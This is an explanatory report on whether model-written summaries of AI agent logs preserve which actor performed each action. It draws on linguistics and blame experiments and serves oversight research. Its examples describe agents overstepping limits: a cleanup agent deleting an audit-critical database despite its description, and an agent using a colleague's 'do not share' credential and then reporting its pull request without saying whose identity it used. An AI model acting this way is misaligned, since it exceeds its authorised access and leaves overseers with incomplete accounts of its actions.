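# Whether AI summaries of agent actions and incidents preserve who did what

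## What it means for a summary to preserve who did what

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, send messages and edit files, sometimes alongside other agents. Its log, also called a trace, transcript or trajectory, is the step-by-step record of what it read, wrote and did. Logs are long, so a second language model often reads them in place of a person and writes a summary, an alert or an incident report. People then use that text to decide what went wrong and whom to hold accountable. The text preserves who did what if someone who never opens the log can tell which actor (a person, an organisation or an AI agent) performed each action that matters.

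### From a run to a summary

A run begins when someone gives the agent a task. The model writes out some reasoning, chooses an action such as a database query, receives the result and repeats this until it stops. Extra code around the agent records these steps in a log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes these logs as semi-structured. The recording software defines some fields, such as the model's identifier and which step called which, and the rest is free text, including questions, retrieved documents and the model's own messages. Some recording tools capture only single calls to a model or a program, some follow a whole run, and some also capture messages between agents. Without those messages, a log may not show that one agent acted because another told it to.

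A common format for agent logs is a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant or tool) and some content. The role doesn't identify the agent, so if two agents share a run, both may appear as "assistant" unless another field distinguishes them. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system built on this format. A program rearranges the messages into a table of thoughts, actions and observations. One model shortens the overlong entries, another looks for errors and their causes in the shortened table, and a third combines the findings from many runs into a report for engineers. If the first model drops a name, the second has to look for causes without it.

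People use AI summaries because agent logs are long. A single task can involve thousands of tool calls. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual logs run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), of which practitioners inspect a small subset. Ordinary programs can count messages or search for "permission denied", as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains, but they do not produce an account of what happened. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, says such an account is useful only if it stays faithful to concrete evidence.

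Real decisions depend on these summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for misuse. A model reduces each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. It then summarises those summaries, usually for one user at a time, and cites representative interactions. A staff member reads the top-level summary and, if it points to a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban. When staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals, they rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. These figures are good, but the case is fairly easy because a reader who opens a report on one user's account already knows whose conduct is in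 question.

It is harder to tell who acted when companies monitor their own agents at work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) describes models that read logs after the fact and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge the flagged activity and choose a response. The companies worry that a model might sabotage their work, and a reviewer who cannot tell the agent's actions from an employee's does not know which of them to investigate.

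### One log, four summaries

The following log is invented. Dana works at a company that runs two AI agents, a planning agent and a cleanup agent. Both reach the company's databases through svc-ops, a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person.

| Line | Actor | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | dana | Asks the planning agent to free storage by removing databases that nobody uses |
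| 2 | Planning agent | svc-ops | Lists the databases; "orders" shows no reads for 90 days |
| 3 | Planning agent | none | Tells the cleanup agent that "orders" is unused and to delete it |
| 4 | Cleanup agent | svc-ops | Opens the description of "orders", which reads "Needed for the yearly audit" |
| 5 | Cleanup agent | svc-ops | Runs the command that deletes "orders" |
| 6 | Database server | none | Confirms the deletion and gives svc-ops as the account behind it |

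Four models might condense it like this:

- Faithful: "The cleanup agent deleted the orders database on the planning agent's instruction, although its description said the yearly audit needed it. Dana had asked the planning agent to remove unused databases."
- Erasure: "During a storage cleanup, the orders database was deleted."
- Misattribution: "During a storage cleanup, the planning agent deleted the orders database."
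- Fabrication: "An intruder logged in as svc-ops and deleted the orders database."

Erasure means that the summary omits an actor named in the log. The sentence in the example is true, and a careful reader can notice the gap and go back to the log. Misattribution credits a real action to the wrong actor. It leaves no gap to notice, and in this case a quick check of the log might miss the error, because the planning agent appears two lines above the deletion, talking about deleting the same database. Fabrication adds an actor who is absent from the log or attributes to someone an action that never happened. "The cleanup agent copied the customer records before deleting them" would be a fabrication, even though the cleanup agent did delete the database.

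Some summaries are harder to classify. "Svc-ops deleted the orders database" has a subject and an active verb, and the server's confirmation supports it. But it still counts as erasure, because two agents use that account and the summary omits which one deleted the database, even though the log records it.

### Wording that removes the actor

Agentless wording describes an event without naming an actor. ("Agent" here is the linguistic term for the doer of an action, not an AI agent.) Agentive wording makes the actor the subject, as in "the cleanup agent deleted the database".

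The passive voice is usually blamed for missing actors, but only short passives leave the actor out. The linguist Pullum (2014), in *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive*, distinguishes them from long passives. "The database was deleted by the cleanup agent" is a long passive, and its "by" phrase names the actor and even puts some stress on it. "The database was deleted" is a short passive, which still implies that someone or something was responsible but doesn't say who.

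An intransitive verb, one that takes no object, removes even the implication that someone acted. Database engineers "drop" a table when they delete it, but "the table dropped" sounds as if the table did so by itself. A noun made from a verb can have much the same effect, as in "a deletion occurred at 09:04". When Columbia Journalism Review asked linguists about the phrase "officer-involved shooting", Claire Moore-Cantwell of UCLA explained that English shows who shot whom by making one person the subject and the other the object. A noun phrase can't easily include both. Even "police shooting" could mean that an officer fired or that someone shot an officer. "The cleanup agent deletion" is also ambiguous, and could easily mean that somebody deleted the cleanup agent.

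*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2024), a study of American television news about police killings, found that wording changes readers' judgements of the officer. It ranks these forms from clearest to least clear in showing causation: the active sentence, the passive, the noun, the passive with no actor, and the intransitive verb. Software that searched summaries for passives would therefore be a poor way to detect erased actors, because it would flag harmless passives that name the actor and miss "a deletion occurred", which is grammatically active. Pullum collected published complaints that mistake active clauses for passives, including "mistakes happened" and "bombs land".

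A sentence can also have a grammatical actor and still hide the one that matters, because a tool or an organisation stands in for a person. Moreno-Medina and colleagues open with a Los Angeles police statement about the killing of a 14-year-old girl, in which "one of the officer's rounds penetrated a wall" makes a bullet the subject. *Drones and passivity*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discusses the headline "Convoy bombed by drone", a passive that keeps its "by" phrase but leaves out whoever was flying the drone. That omission matters because American law treats a covert CIA operation differently from a military one, as the magazine essay that the post criticises for its grammar points out. In the invented log, "the company deleted the database" and "a script deleted the database" would hide the person in the same way, and this is easy to miss because the sentences look complete.

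This report treats whoever issued the command as the actor, which in this case is the cleanup agent. One could argue that the real actor is Dana or the company, since the agent is a tool the company uses. A good summary also names the people and agents behind the command.

Many agentless sentences do no harm. For example, a summary might say, "The cleanup agent carried out the instruction at 09:04. The orders database was deleted, and the server confirmed it." The reader can tell from the first sentence that the agent deleted the database. Pullum gives a grammatical reason for leaving the agent out of the second sentence. Whatever follows "by" has to be at least as new to the reader as the subject, so "the orders database was deleted by it" sounds wrong straight after a sentence about the cleanup agent. He also defends the short passive where the actor is irrelevant or unknowable. Counting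 agentless sentences would therefore overstate how often summaries lose the actor, and a fair test has to look at the whole summary. But if someone pastes only the second sentence into an alert, its readers can't tell who deleted the database.

### Act, cause, responsibility and blame

"Who did it?" can mean who performed the act, who caused the outcome, who was responsible for it, or who is to blame. The log shows that the cleanup agent performed the act, because it ran the command. The outcome had several causes. The database would still exist if Dana had not asked for space, if the planning agent had not taken 90 quiet days as proof of disuse, or if the cleanup agent had stopped at the description. Whoever gave svc-ops permission to delete databases also contributed, but does not appear in the log.

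*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of responsibility and blame from attribution theory, a branch of social psychology. Responsibility is the extent to which someone is accountable for an event, given their causal part in it, their control over it, and mitigating factors such as coercion or ignorance. Someone is to blame if they also deserve moral criticism after their excuses and justifications are considered. Responsibility requires causation and blame requires responsibility, but a person can cause an event without being responsible for it, or be responsible without being to blame. The judgement depends on whether the person intended the action, acted freely, knew or should have known the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so.

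One of their scenarios shows how much the answers can differ. A general orders a practice strike through a platoon leader and a soldier, and lets the platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one of them, which the platoon leader and the soldier know but the general does not. The platoon leader picks that building anyway. A report that the soldier fired on the building would describe the act correctly but omit that the platoon leader chose the target.

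The same can happen with the deleted database. "The cleanup agent deleted the orders database" is accurate, but an engineer who read only that would probably restrict the cleanup agent and leave the planning agent free to order the deletion of another inactive database. Adding "on the planning agent's instruction" fixes this but makes the cleanup agent look as if it was only following orders, although it had just opened a description saying that the audit needed the data. Both versions have the right names, but they give the reader different facts about what each agent knew and controlled.

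*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) poses the general problem: if Agent A asks Agent B to delete a file and B does so, who is accountable? It answers with a list of things to log. This is sensible because a log can record the facts needed to judge accountability without making the judgement. Similarly, a summary has to describe the act correctly and include the facts that bear on the other three questions. It does not need to settle the dispute over whether an AI agent can deserve blame at all.

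### When the log itself lacks the actor

Suppose the database server's confirmation is the only surviving record. It shows svc-ops but not which agent was using it, so the best available summary is "one of the agents using svc-ops deleted the orders database". A model that named the cleanup agent would be correct only by luck.

The problem is worse when an agent works under a person's login, because the log then names the person instead of the agent. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), nobody can tell from a downstream log whether the person or the agent took the action. A summary can therefore match the log and still attribute the agent's action to the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, reports that agents often work under people's logins today,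 and that credentials naming both the person and the agent would fix the problem.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an example in which the user's access token has expired and the agent finds another, labeled with a colleague's name, Priya, and the words "do not share". The agent uses it to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), then reports the pull request to the user without saying whose identity opened it. The shared record now shows Priya as the author. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that draw on a shared store of logins from 99 users of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. There, an agent can act in the wrong person's account without anyone ignoring a warning or intending harm, because the store returned someone else's login.

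Handoffs between agents also get lost. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that shows Agent B calling an outside service, but not that Agent A started the task or that B picked, during the run, the add-on that made the call. If the software has no field for the delegating agent, more entries of the same kind will not show who delegated the task.

Some actions never appear in the agent's log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that, by default, the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's log lists three emails, but the gateway, a separate system that the messages pass through, shows four. A model that summarised only the agent's log could not mention the fourth email.

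Nian and colleagues conclude that fields nobody captured cannot be added afterwards. They describe a partial workaround in which models embed a statistical signal in their text as they generate it, so that an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method credited 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent, but with every agent identifier stripped out, attribution to the right agent fell to between 21 and 25%. The signal must also be embedded when the text is generated, so it is another form of record. Because it identifies only who wrote a passage, it would not reveal which agent had used svc-ops to delete a database.

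## Experiments on readers: how wording changes blame

Leaving out the actor matters for oversight if it changes what readers decide. Psychologists have tested this since at least 2010 with stories about accidents and killings, and more recently with stories about AI systems. In the usual experiment, two groups read about the same event. One text makes a person the subject of the verbs that describe the harm, and the other does not. Both groups then rate how much blame the person deserves, or set a fine. Researchers assign the texts at random, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the wording.

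### A restaurant fire and a televised accident

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from dinner. In the agentive version, "she flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle", then toppled the candle, overturned the table and ignited the tablecloth and the carpet. In the other version, "her napkin flopped on the centerpiece candle", the candle toppled, the table overturned, and the tablecloth and carpet ignited. Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, but the first uses the verbs transitively with Mrs Smith as the subject, and the second uses them intransitively with the objects as subjects.

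The students rated Mrs Smith's blame from 1 to 7 and said how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay. Average blame was 4.83 after the agentive story and 4.01 after the agentless one. The average payment was $935 after the agentive story, 36% more than the $689 after the agentless one. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Many readers of the agentless story still blamed her more than many readers of the agentive one did.

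Any reader of the agentless story can still work out that Mrs Smith caused the damage. She stands up, reaches for the napkin and jumps back, and each time something falls over or catches fire. The experiment therefore tests the effect of wording that plays down a known actor, which is a milder change than leaving the actor out.

The larger payment might simply follow from the greater blame. To test this, Fausey and Boroditsky gave the same stories to another 179 students and added that an independent panel had scored Mrs Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. These students only had to name a payment. The panel's score made a large difference, with average payments of $426, $615 and $974. The wording had a smaller effect, with an average of $731 after the agentive story, 26% more than the $578 after the agentless one. The researchers conclude that wording can affect a penalty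 even when someone else has already decided the question of guilt. That is plausible, but the students did not have to accept the panel's score, and the researchers did not ask how much they blamed Mrs Smith themselves. The wording may still have affected the payments by changing how much the students blamed her.

A third study used an event recorded on video. At the 2004 Super Bowl, a dance move by Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on national television. Of the 589 online participants, 97% had heard of the incident and 68% had already seen the video. They read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some only read the text, some read it and then watched a six-second clip, and some watched the clip before reading. They divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance, and said how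 much each performer and the broadcaster, CBS, should have paid in fines.

| Study | Readers | Average judgement | Agentive text | Agentless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 students | Mrs Smith's blame, 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | 236 students | Her payment, out of $1,500 | $935 | $689 |
| Fire with a panel's blame score | 179 students | Her payment, out of $1,500 | $731 | $578 |
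| Televised incident | 589 online participants | Timberlake's share of blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| Televised incident | 589 online participants | Share put down to chance | 33.9% | 42.9% |
| Televised incident | 589 online participants | Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The agentless version shifted blame from Timberlake to chance. Jackson's share stayed at about 27%, and the wording did not change the fines for her or CBS. Timberlake's fine differed by 53% between the versions, although 57% of participants gave him no fine, probably because they had read in the question that a court had dismissed the real one. Of those who read the agentive text, 47% fined him, compared with 39% of those who read the agentless one. The effect of wording was about the same whether or not people watched the clip.

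### Whether the effect holds up elsewhere

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies in English with American adults and in Croatian with students in Croatia. They preregistered the work, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The English results matched the originals. The Croatian students blamed Mrs Smith slightly more after the agentive story but did not charge her more, and the wording had no detectable effect on them in the version with the panel's score. *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, the entry for the original experiments in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and gives its outcome as mixed.

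*Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a University of Zagreb master's thesis on linguistic agency and blame for accidents, compares the size of the effect on blame across studies. It was 0.53 standard deviations in the original study, 0.58 in the English replication and 0.18 in the Croatian one. One possible explanation is that Croatian speakers describe accidents without an actor more often than English speakers do, so the agentless story sounds less unusual to them. No one has measured whether Croatian speakers do this more often. Another possible explanation is that Croatians don't expect a restaurant guest to pay for accidental damage, even if the guest is at fault. This could explain the lack of an effect on payments, but not the smaller effect on blame.

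Posavec then tested whether the effect extends beyond restaurant fires. He wrote 13 new stories about accidents, and 462 Croatian speakers aged 18 to 30 read a randomly chosen version of each. They rated blame from 1 to 7 and set a punishment suited to the story, such as a payment or a number of days doing a chore. The agentive version raised blame in four stories (a delivery, a laundry accident, a seminar paper and a drone crash) but did not change the punishment in any. Only the drone story's effect remained significant under a stricter threshold, which accounts for the few results that will look significant by chance among so many comparisons. In four of the other stories, average blame was slightly higher after the agentless version.

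Some features of the study may have hidden real effects. The participants were unpaid, and more than a third of those who opened the questionnaire abandoned it. By the second story, those who continued could probably tell that the same two questions would follow every time, which may have made them read more critically than someone who sees a single story. Posavec tried to allow for this by always showing a story about damage at a company first and changing six verbs in it, as in the restaurant fire. That story showed no effect either (4.39 for the agentive version and 4.51 for the agentless one). So the 36% rise in Mrs Smith's bill is a poor guide to how wording would affect judgments of another incident.

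In the drone story, a man steers a drone clumsily and it hits a cyclist. Readers blamed the man less when they read the agentless version, in which the drone heads for the cyclist and crashes into the bicycle (4.83 against 5.40). Posavec points out that no other story in the set makes a second moving thing the actor. He noticed this only after seeing the results, so it is a guess about why the effect appeared there. But the wording resembles the headline "Convoy bombed by drone", which names the machine instead of the person who controls it, and someone summarizing an AI agent's work could write such a sentence in many places.

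Agentive wording does not always make readers harsher. In an experiment by Birk and Kausel (2016), described by Posavec, a manager's mistake led to unfair bonuses. Readers of the agentive account found the manager's conduct more unfair and said they would be more likely to complain. Wang and McGlone (2019), however, varied the wording of apologies. When people apologised in agentive terms, readers considered their behaviour less harmful and less intentional, and thought they had accepted more responsibility. Naming themselves as the actor seems to help people who are at fault, at least when they are also apologising.

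### Wording as a sign of what the writer thinks

Outside an experiment, people choose their words partly based on what they believe happened. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023) showed participants an event in which a person caused damage on purpose, caused it by accident or stood by. Participants described what they had seen and said how much the person should pay. Those who thought the act was intentional used transitive verbs more often, and those who gave agentive descriptions tended to assign higher payments. The researchers published only a short abstract without figures, and the findings are correlational. They suggest that judgements of intent may shape wording as well as the reverse.

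If so, readers have some reason to treat agentive wording as evidence. Fausey and Boroditsky raise this possibility, citing work by Sher and McKenzie on why two descriptions of the same facts may carry different information. A student who charges Mrs Smith more after reading that she "toppled the candle" may be sensibly guessing that the narrator thought her careless. That guess is sensible only if the narrator chose the verb for that reason. A language model may write "the database was deleted" because that phrasing is common in incident reports, and its reader would then be inferring fault from a stylistic habit.

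An interpreter's wording can affect how a listener assigns blame. In a police interview, a Spanish-speaking suspect in Northern California who had dropped a woman said "se me cayó", which Fausey and Boroditsky translate roughly as "to me it happened that she fell". The interpreter rendered this in ordinary English as "I dropped her". According to Posavec's summary of the linguist Luna Filipović's analysis, the officer took the translation as an admission of guilt. The translation named the right actor but left out the Spanish phrase's indication that the fall was an accident.

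Court records show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 76% of the cases whose record contained "broke it" and 70% of those with "it broke". The figures were 77% for "burned it" and 57% for "it burned", and in killing cases they were 65% for "killed" and 56% for "died". The researchers warn that the wording may not have caused the verdicts, since witnesses may have used agentive verbs more often about defendants who were guilty.

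The same limitation applies to studies of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame* (Zhou, Smith and Lee, 2021) examined more than 22,000 posts and found that verdicts were associated with how often posters used the passive about themselves and how often they appeared as the doer or the sufferer of an action. *The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023) analysed about 32,700 posts and found that posters who described themselves in less powerful words tended to receive less blame. These patterns are consistent with the experiments, but someone who behaved badly also has more reason to write evasively.

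Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, had at least five people read each of 1,821 local American crime stories, rate how likely the suspect was to be guilty, and highlight the passages that influenced their rating. Readers often highlighted words that signal doubt or attribute a claim to someone else, such as "allegedly" and "police say". The paper also cites an earlier experiment by members of the same group, in which such hedges changed what readers thought the author believed but not their own view of the suspect's guilt. If that holds for incident reports, writing "the cleanup agent allegedly deleted the database" would do little to stop readers from blaming an agent that the summary had wrongly named.

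### Leaving the killer out of a news story

The restaurant stories compare transitive with intransitive verbs. Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested a wider range of wordings in their study of police killings, including the passive. In a preregistered experiment, 2,402 American adults read a short news story about a real killing with the names removed. The story had one of four headlines, which reported that:

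- a police officer killed a 52-year-old man;
- a 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer;
- a 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting;
- a 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting.

The body of the story followed the same pattern as its headline. Half the participants also read that the man "was reportedly armed".

The passive version that named the officer made no significant difference. The two versions that did not identify the officer as the killer lowered the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. They also lowered support for penalties from the police department by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%. Saying that the man was reportedly armed, which bears directly on whether the officer was justified, lowered the share who held the officer morally responsible by the same 9 points, but it reduced support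 for the two kinds of penalties much more (by 19% and 22%).

This is good evidence that a missing actor matters more than the passive voice. If a monitor writes "the database was deleted by the cleanup agent", the passive voice probably does its readers little harm. The wording effects looked larger when the story did not mention a weapon, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

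At the end, participants retold the story in their own words. Two research assistants, who did not know which version each person had read, checked half of the retellings for a statement that the officer shot or killed the man. Of those who read the active version, 92% included such a statement. The figure was almost the same for readers of the two "was killed" versions, but 16 percentage points lower for readers of the version in which he "died". The researchers infer that wording can work in two ways. Readers of "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" generally understood who did it but still held the officer less responsible. Some readers of "died" did not report that the officer had done it.

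People also copied the grammar of the original when they retold the story. Of those who had read the active version, 7% described the killing without an explicit actor. The share was 12 percentage points higher among those who read "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" and 22 points higher among those who read "died". One writer's omission can therefore reach people who never saw the first text. Something similar seems to happen between the police and the press. Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared official statements from six police departments with television coverage of the same shootings, and found that vaguer statements went with vaguer coverage. In AI monitoring, a model may summarise other summaries before a person reads anything, so an omission could be passed on several times. These results come from people, though, and a model might behave differently.

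In American television news from 2013 to 2019, 35.6% of stories about police killings contained some wording that obscured responsibility, compared with 28.8% of stories about killings by civilians whose names were known. This count includes passives that name the officer. The researchers also matched the coverage to a national survey. People expressed more support for police funding where recent local news had used more of this wording. Coverage in the week after the survey showed no such relationship. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers do not know whether the respondents had watched the news.

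Word choice, like grammar, can soften an account. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* reports experiments with 3,081 people in which euphemisms made wrongdoing seem less severe and reduced the wish to punish it. When the researchers had readers restate the euphemisms plainly, the effect shrank but did not disappear. So a summary such as "the cleanup agent retired the orders database" could name the right actor and still make the deletion sound routine.

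### When the actor is an AI system

Some companies have argued that they are not legally responsible for what their AI systems tell people. If readers hold a company less responsible when its AI system is the subject of the sentence, an ordinary way of writing about AI would favour the companies that make it. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports this effect, but the evidence it presents is weak.

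A group of 122 students at the University of South Carolina read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from a company called Health A.I. The model recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people go to hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" advice based on "what it knew" and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company created a model that "was designed to provide" advice from "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the company, the AI system and the patients on separate 100-point scales, and reported how much experience they had with AI.

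| Average responsibility | Agent version (57 readers) | Instrument version (65 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI system | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average responsibility rating is almost three points higher in the agent version, although a gap that small could easily be chance. It would be lower if the agent version had moved responsibility from the company to the AI system. The AI system's rating barely changes. Students rated the two on separate scales and could rate both highly, so the experiment measures a transfer of responsibility less directly than the Super Bowl study, where the shares had to add up to 100%.

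Petersen and Almor reasonably object that averages are a poor guide here because the ratings clustered around values such as 0, 50 and 100. They used a regression suited to such data, with AI experience as a second factor. The effect of the wording on the AI system's rated responsibility depended on experience (interaction, p = 0.032). Less experienced students held the AI system more responsible in the agent version, but more experienced students did not. The effect of the wording alone was not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

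The result for the company is harder to follow. Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible in the agent version (z = −2.01) and that experience strengthened this effect (interaction z = +2.42, p = 0.015). Because the sign of a z value gives the direction of an effect, opposite signs mean that the effect of the wording weakens as experience rises and may eventually reverse, whichever version the analysis takes as its baseline. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that all participants assigned the company less responsibility and that the more experienced did so most strongly. A smaller problem is that the paper gives a p-value of 0.036 for the wording effect, but a z of −2.01 normally corresponds to about 0.044.

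Even without this puzzle, p-values around 0.03 would be modest support. The researchers analysed three sets of ratings and chose between several models for each. They did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. They argue that the sample was large enough because adding the last fifteen participants hardly changed the estimated effect for the AI system, but fifteen people rarely change an estimate already based on more than a hundred. Most of the students also had little experience of AI, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100, so the "more experienced" group were not experts.

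The two stories are also a poor test of leaving out the actor, because the instrument version still names Dr. A.I. after "by". Moreno-Medina and colleagues found no significant effect when they made the same change to the officer's role. The Dr. A.I. stories also differ in more than grammar. "Tried" and "knew" imply that the AI system has a mind, "made an error" puts it at fault, and the instrument version gives the company a larger part. Both versions end with the families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have led readers to focus on the company regardless of the earlier wording. A larger experiment could separate these influences by changing one at a time.

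A larger study found that a related kind of wording had little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had American participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some texts used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to a machine, as in "how they think and make the decisions they do", and others described the same systems without it. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

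The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit some effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on any of the three rankings. For each technology separately, it clearly favoured no effect on the developer's ranking, but some of the results for the user and the AI system were inconclusive. This counts against the idea that anthropomorphic writing shifts blame away from developers. The results come from 718 people, about six times as many as in the Dr. A.I. experiment.

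There are two reasons not to treat this result as a refutation. First, the rankings of the user and the developer may be hard to shift by any kind of reading. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people alarming articles about AI catastrophes to check that a single reading session could change opinions. The articles made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but hardly changed their rankings. Second, the main experiment changed the wording of general articles about AI and kept the incidents the same for both groups, so it tests whether a way of talking about AI carries over to later judgements. A summary describes the incident that its reader has to judge, so the Dr. A.I. experiment, despite its faults, is closer to the problem in that respect.

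*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) instead changed what the human and the AI system did. In one scenario, an AI system instructs a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack banks. In another, they swap roles. Participants assigned more blame and causal responsibility to whichever one did the hacking. This suggests that naming the wrong agent could do more damage than changing the grammar. In the invented log, a summary that attributes the deletion to the planning agent instead of the cleanup agent would probably shift much of the blame to the planning agent too, whether it used the active or the passive voice. The comparison is only approximate, because the planning agent's instruction named the database to delete, while the scenario's instruction left the method open.

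### From readers of stories to reviewers of AI agents

Readers blame an actor less when no sentence states that the actor did the harm, and this is the result most likely to carry over to AI summaries. It appears in the restaurant fire study, its English replication, the Super Bowl study and the police experiment. The size of the effect is much less certain. It ranges from about half a standard deviation for Mrs Smith to nothing detectable in most of the Croatian stories, and there is little basis for predicting how large it would be for a deleted database.

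In nearly all of these experiments, readers could still infer who acted. A summary can omit the actor entirely, but none of the experiments on wording tested that. Moreno-Medina and colleagues kept the phrase "officer-involved shooting" in their vaguest versions because readers could not otherwise have told that police were present. Omitting the actor entirely might have a larger effect, since readers cannot blame an agent they have never heard of. It might also prompt them to ask who did it, which readers of the Mrs Smith story had no need to do. In the Super Bowl experiment, blame shifted from Timberlake to chance. That gives some reason to worry, because an engineer who attributes a deletion to a glitch may never look for the agent that caused it.

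The readers were students or members of the public with no duty to find out what happened, whereas a professional reviewer can open the log. The closest equivalent in the experiments is the Super Bowl clip, and watching it did not noticeably reduce the effect of the wording. But viewers of the clip could still disagree about whether Timberlake was at fault, while a log can settle which agent ran a command. Checking the log would probably correct a reviewer's mistake about who did what, but it might do less to change their impression of how careless the agent was. A reviewer who reads a smooth summary may also see no reason to open the log.

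Most of these studies also measured blame or money, but a reviewer has to decide which agent to restrict, whose permissions to change and whether to investigate further. Even a review that deliberately avoids blame needs to know who acted. The retellings in the police experiment come closest to measuring whether readers knew this, and only the intransitive version clearly reduced that knowledge. A direct test for AI summaries would be fairly simple. Researchers could give engineers the faithful, erased, misattributed and fabricated summaries of one log, then ask them who ran the command, what they would change and whether they wanted to see the log first.

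## Measuring model-written summaries: how often the actor is dropped, swapped or invented

The experiments on readers show what can happen when a text plays down the actor, but not how often models write such texts. A search found no study that checks, event by event, whether summaries of agent logs name the right actor, though one may exist. The closest evidence it found comes from counts of grammatical features in model-written prose and from studies of errors in model-written summaries of news stories and conversations.

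### Fewer passives, more nouns

Models seem to use agentless passives less often than people do. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and gave six models the first 500 words or so of each. They asked the models for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used agentless passives about half as often as the human authors, but it used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. Some nominalisations, such as "deletion", can hide who acted, but others, such as "robustness", involve no actor. Versions of Llama 3 not trained to follow instructions stayed closer to the human rates, so the researchers suspect that this training causes the difference.

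Newer models show the same pattern. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared academic text from GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with published statistics articles. The models used more nominalisations and fewer agentless passives than the human experts. The models' text continued papers from many fields, so some of the gap may come from the subject matter. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared seven open models with people across five kinds of text, including conversation, news and how-to guides. All seven used more nominalisations than people in every kind of text, except for the Qwen models in creative writing. Passives became less common in civil engineering abstracts from 2024, and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental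 Engineers Write?* (2026) links the drop to abstracts that a model had probably influenced.

Sources disagree about whether AI text uses more passives than human writing. *"It is important to consult" a linguist*, a study of medical and financial advice, cites earlier research that found more. Colando and colleagues also cite Reinhart's paper as evidence that models use more passive voice, although that paper found fewer agentless passives in GPT-4o's text than in human writing.

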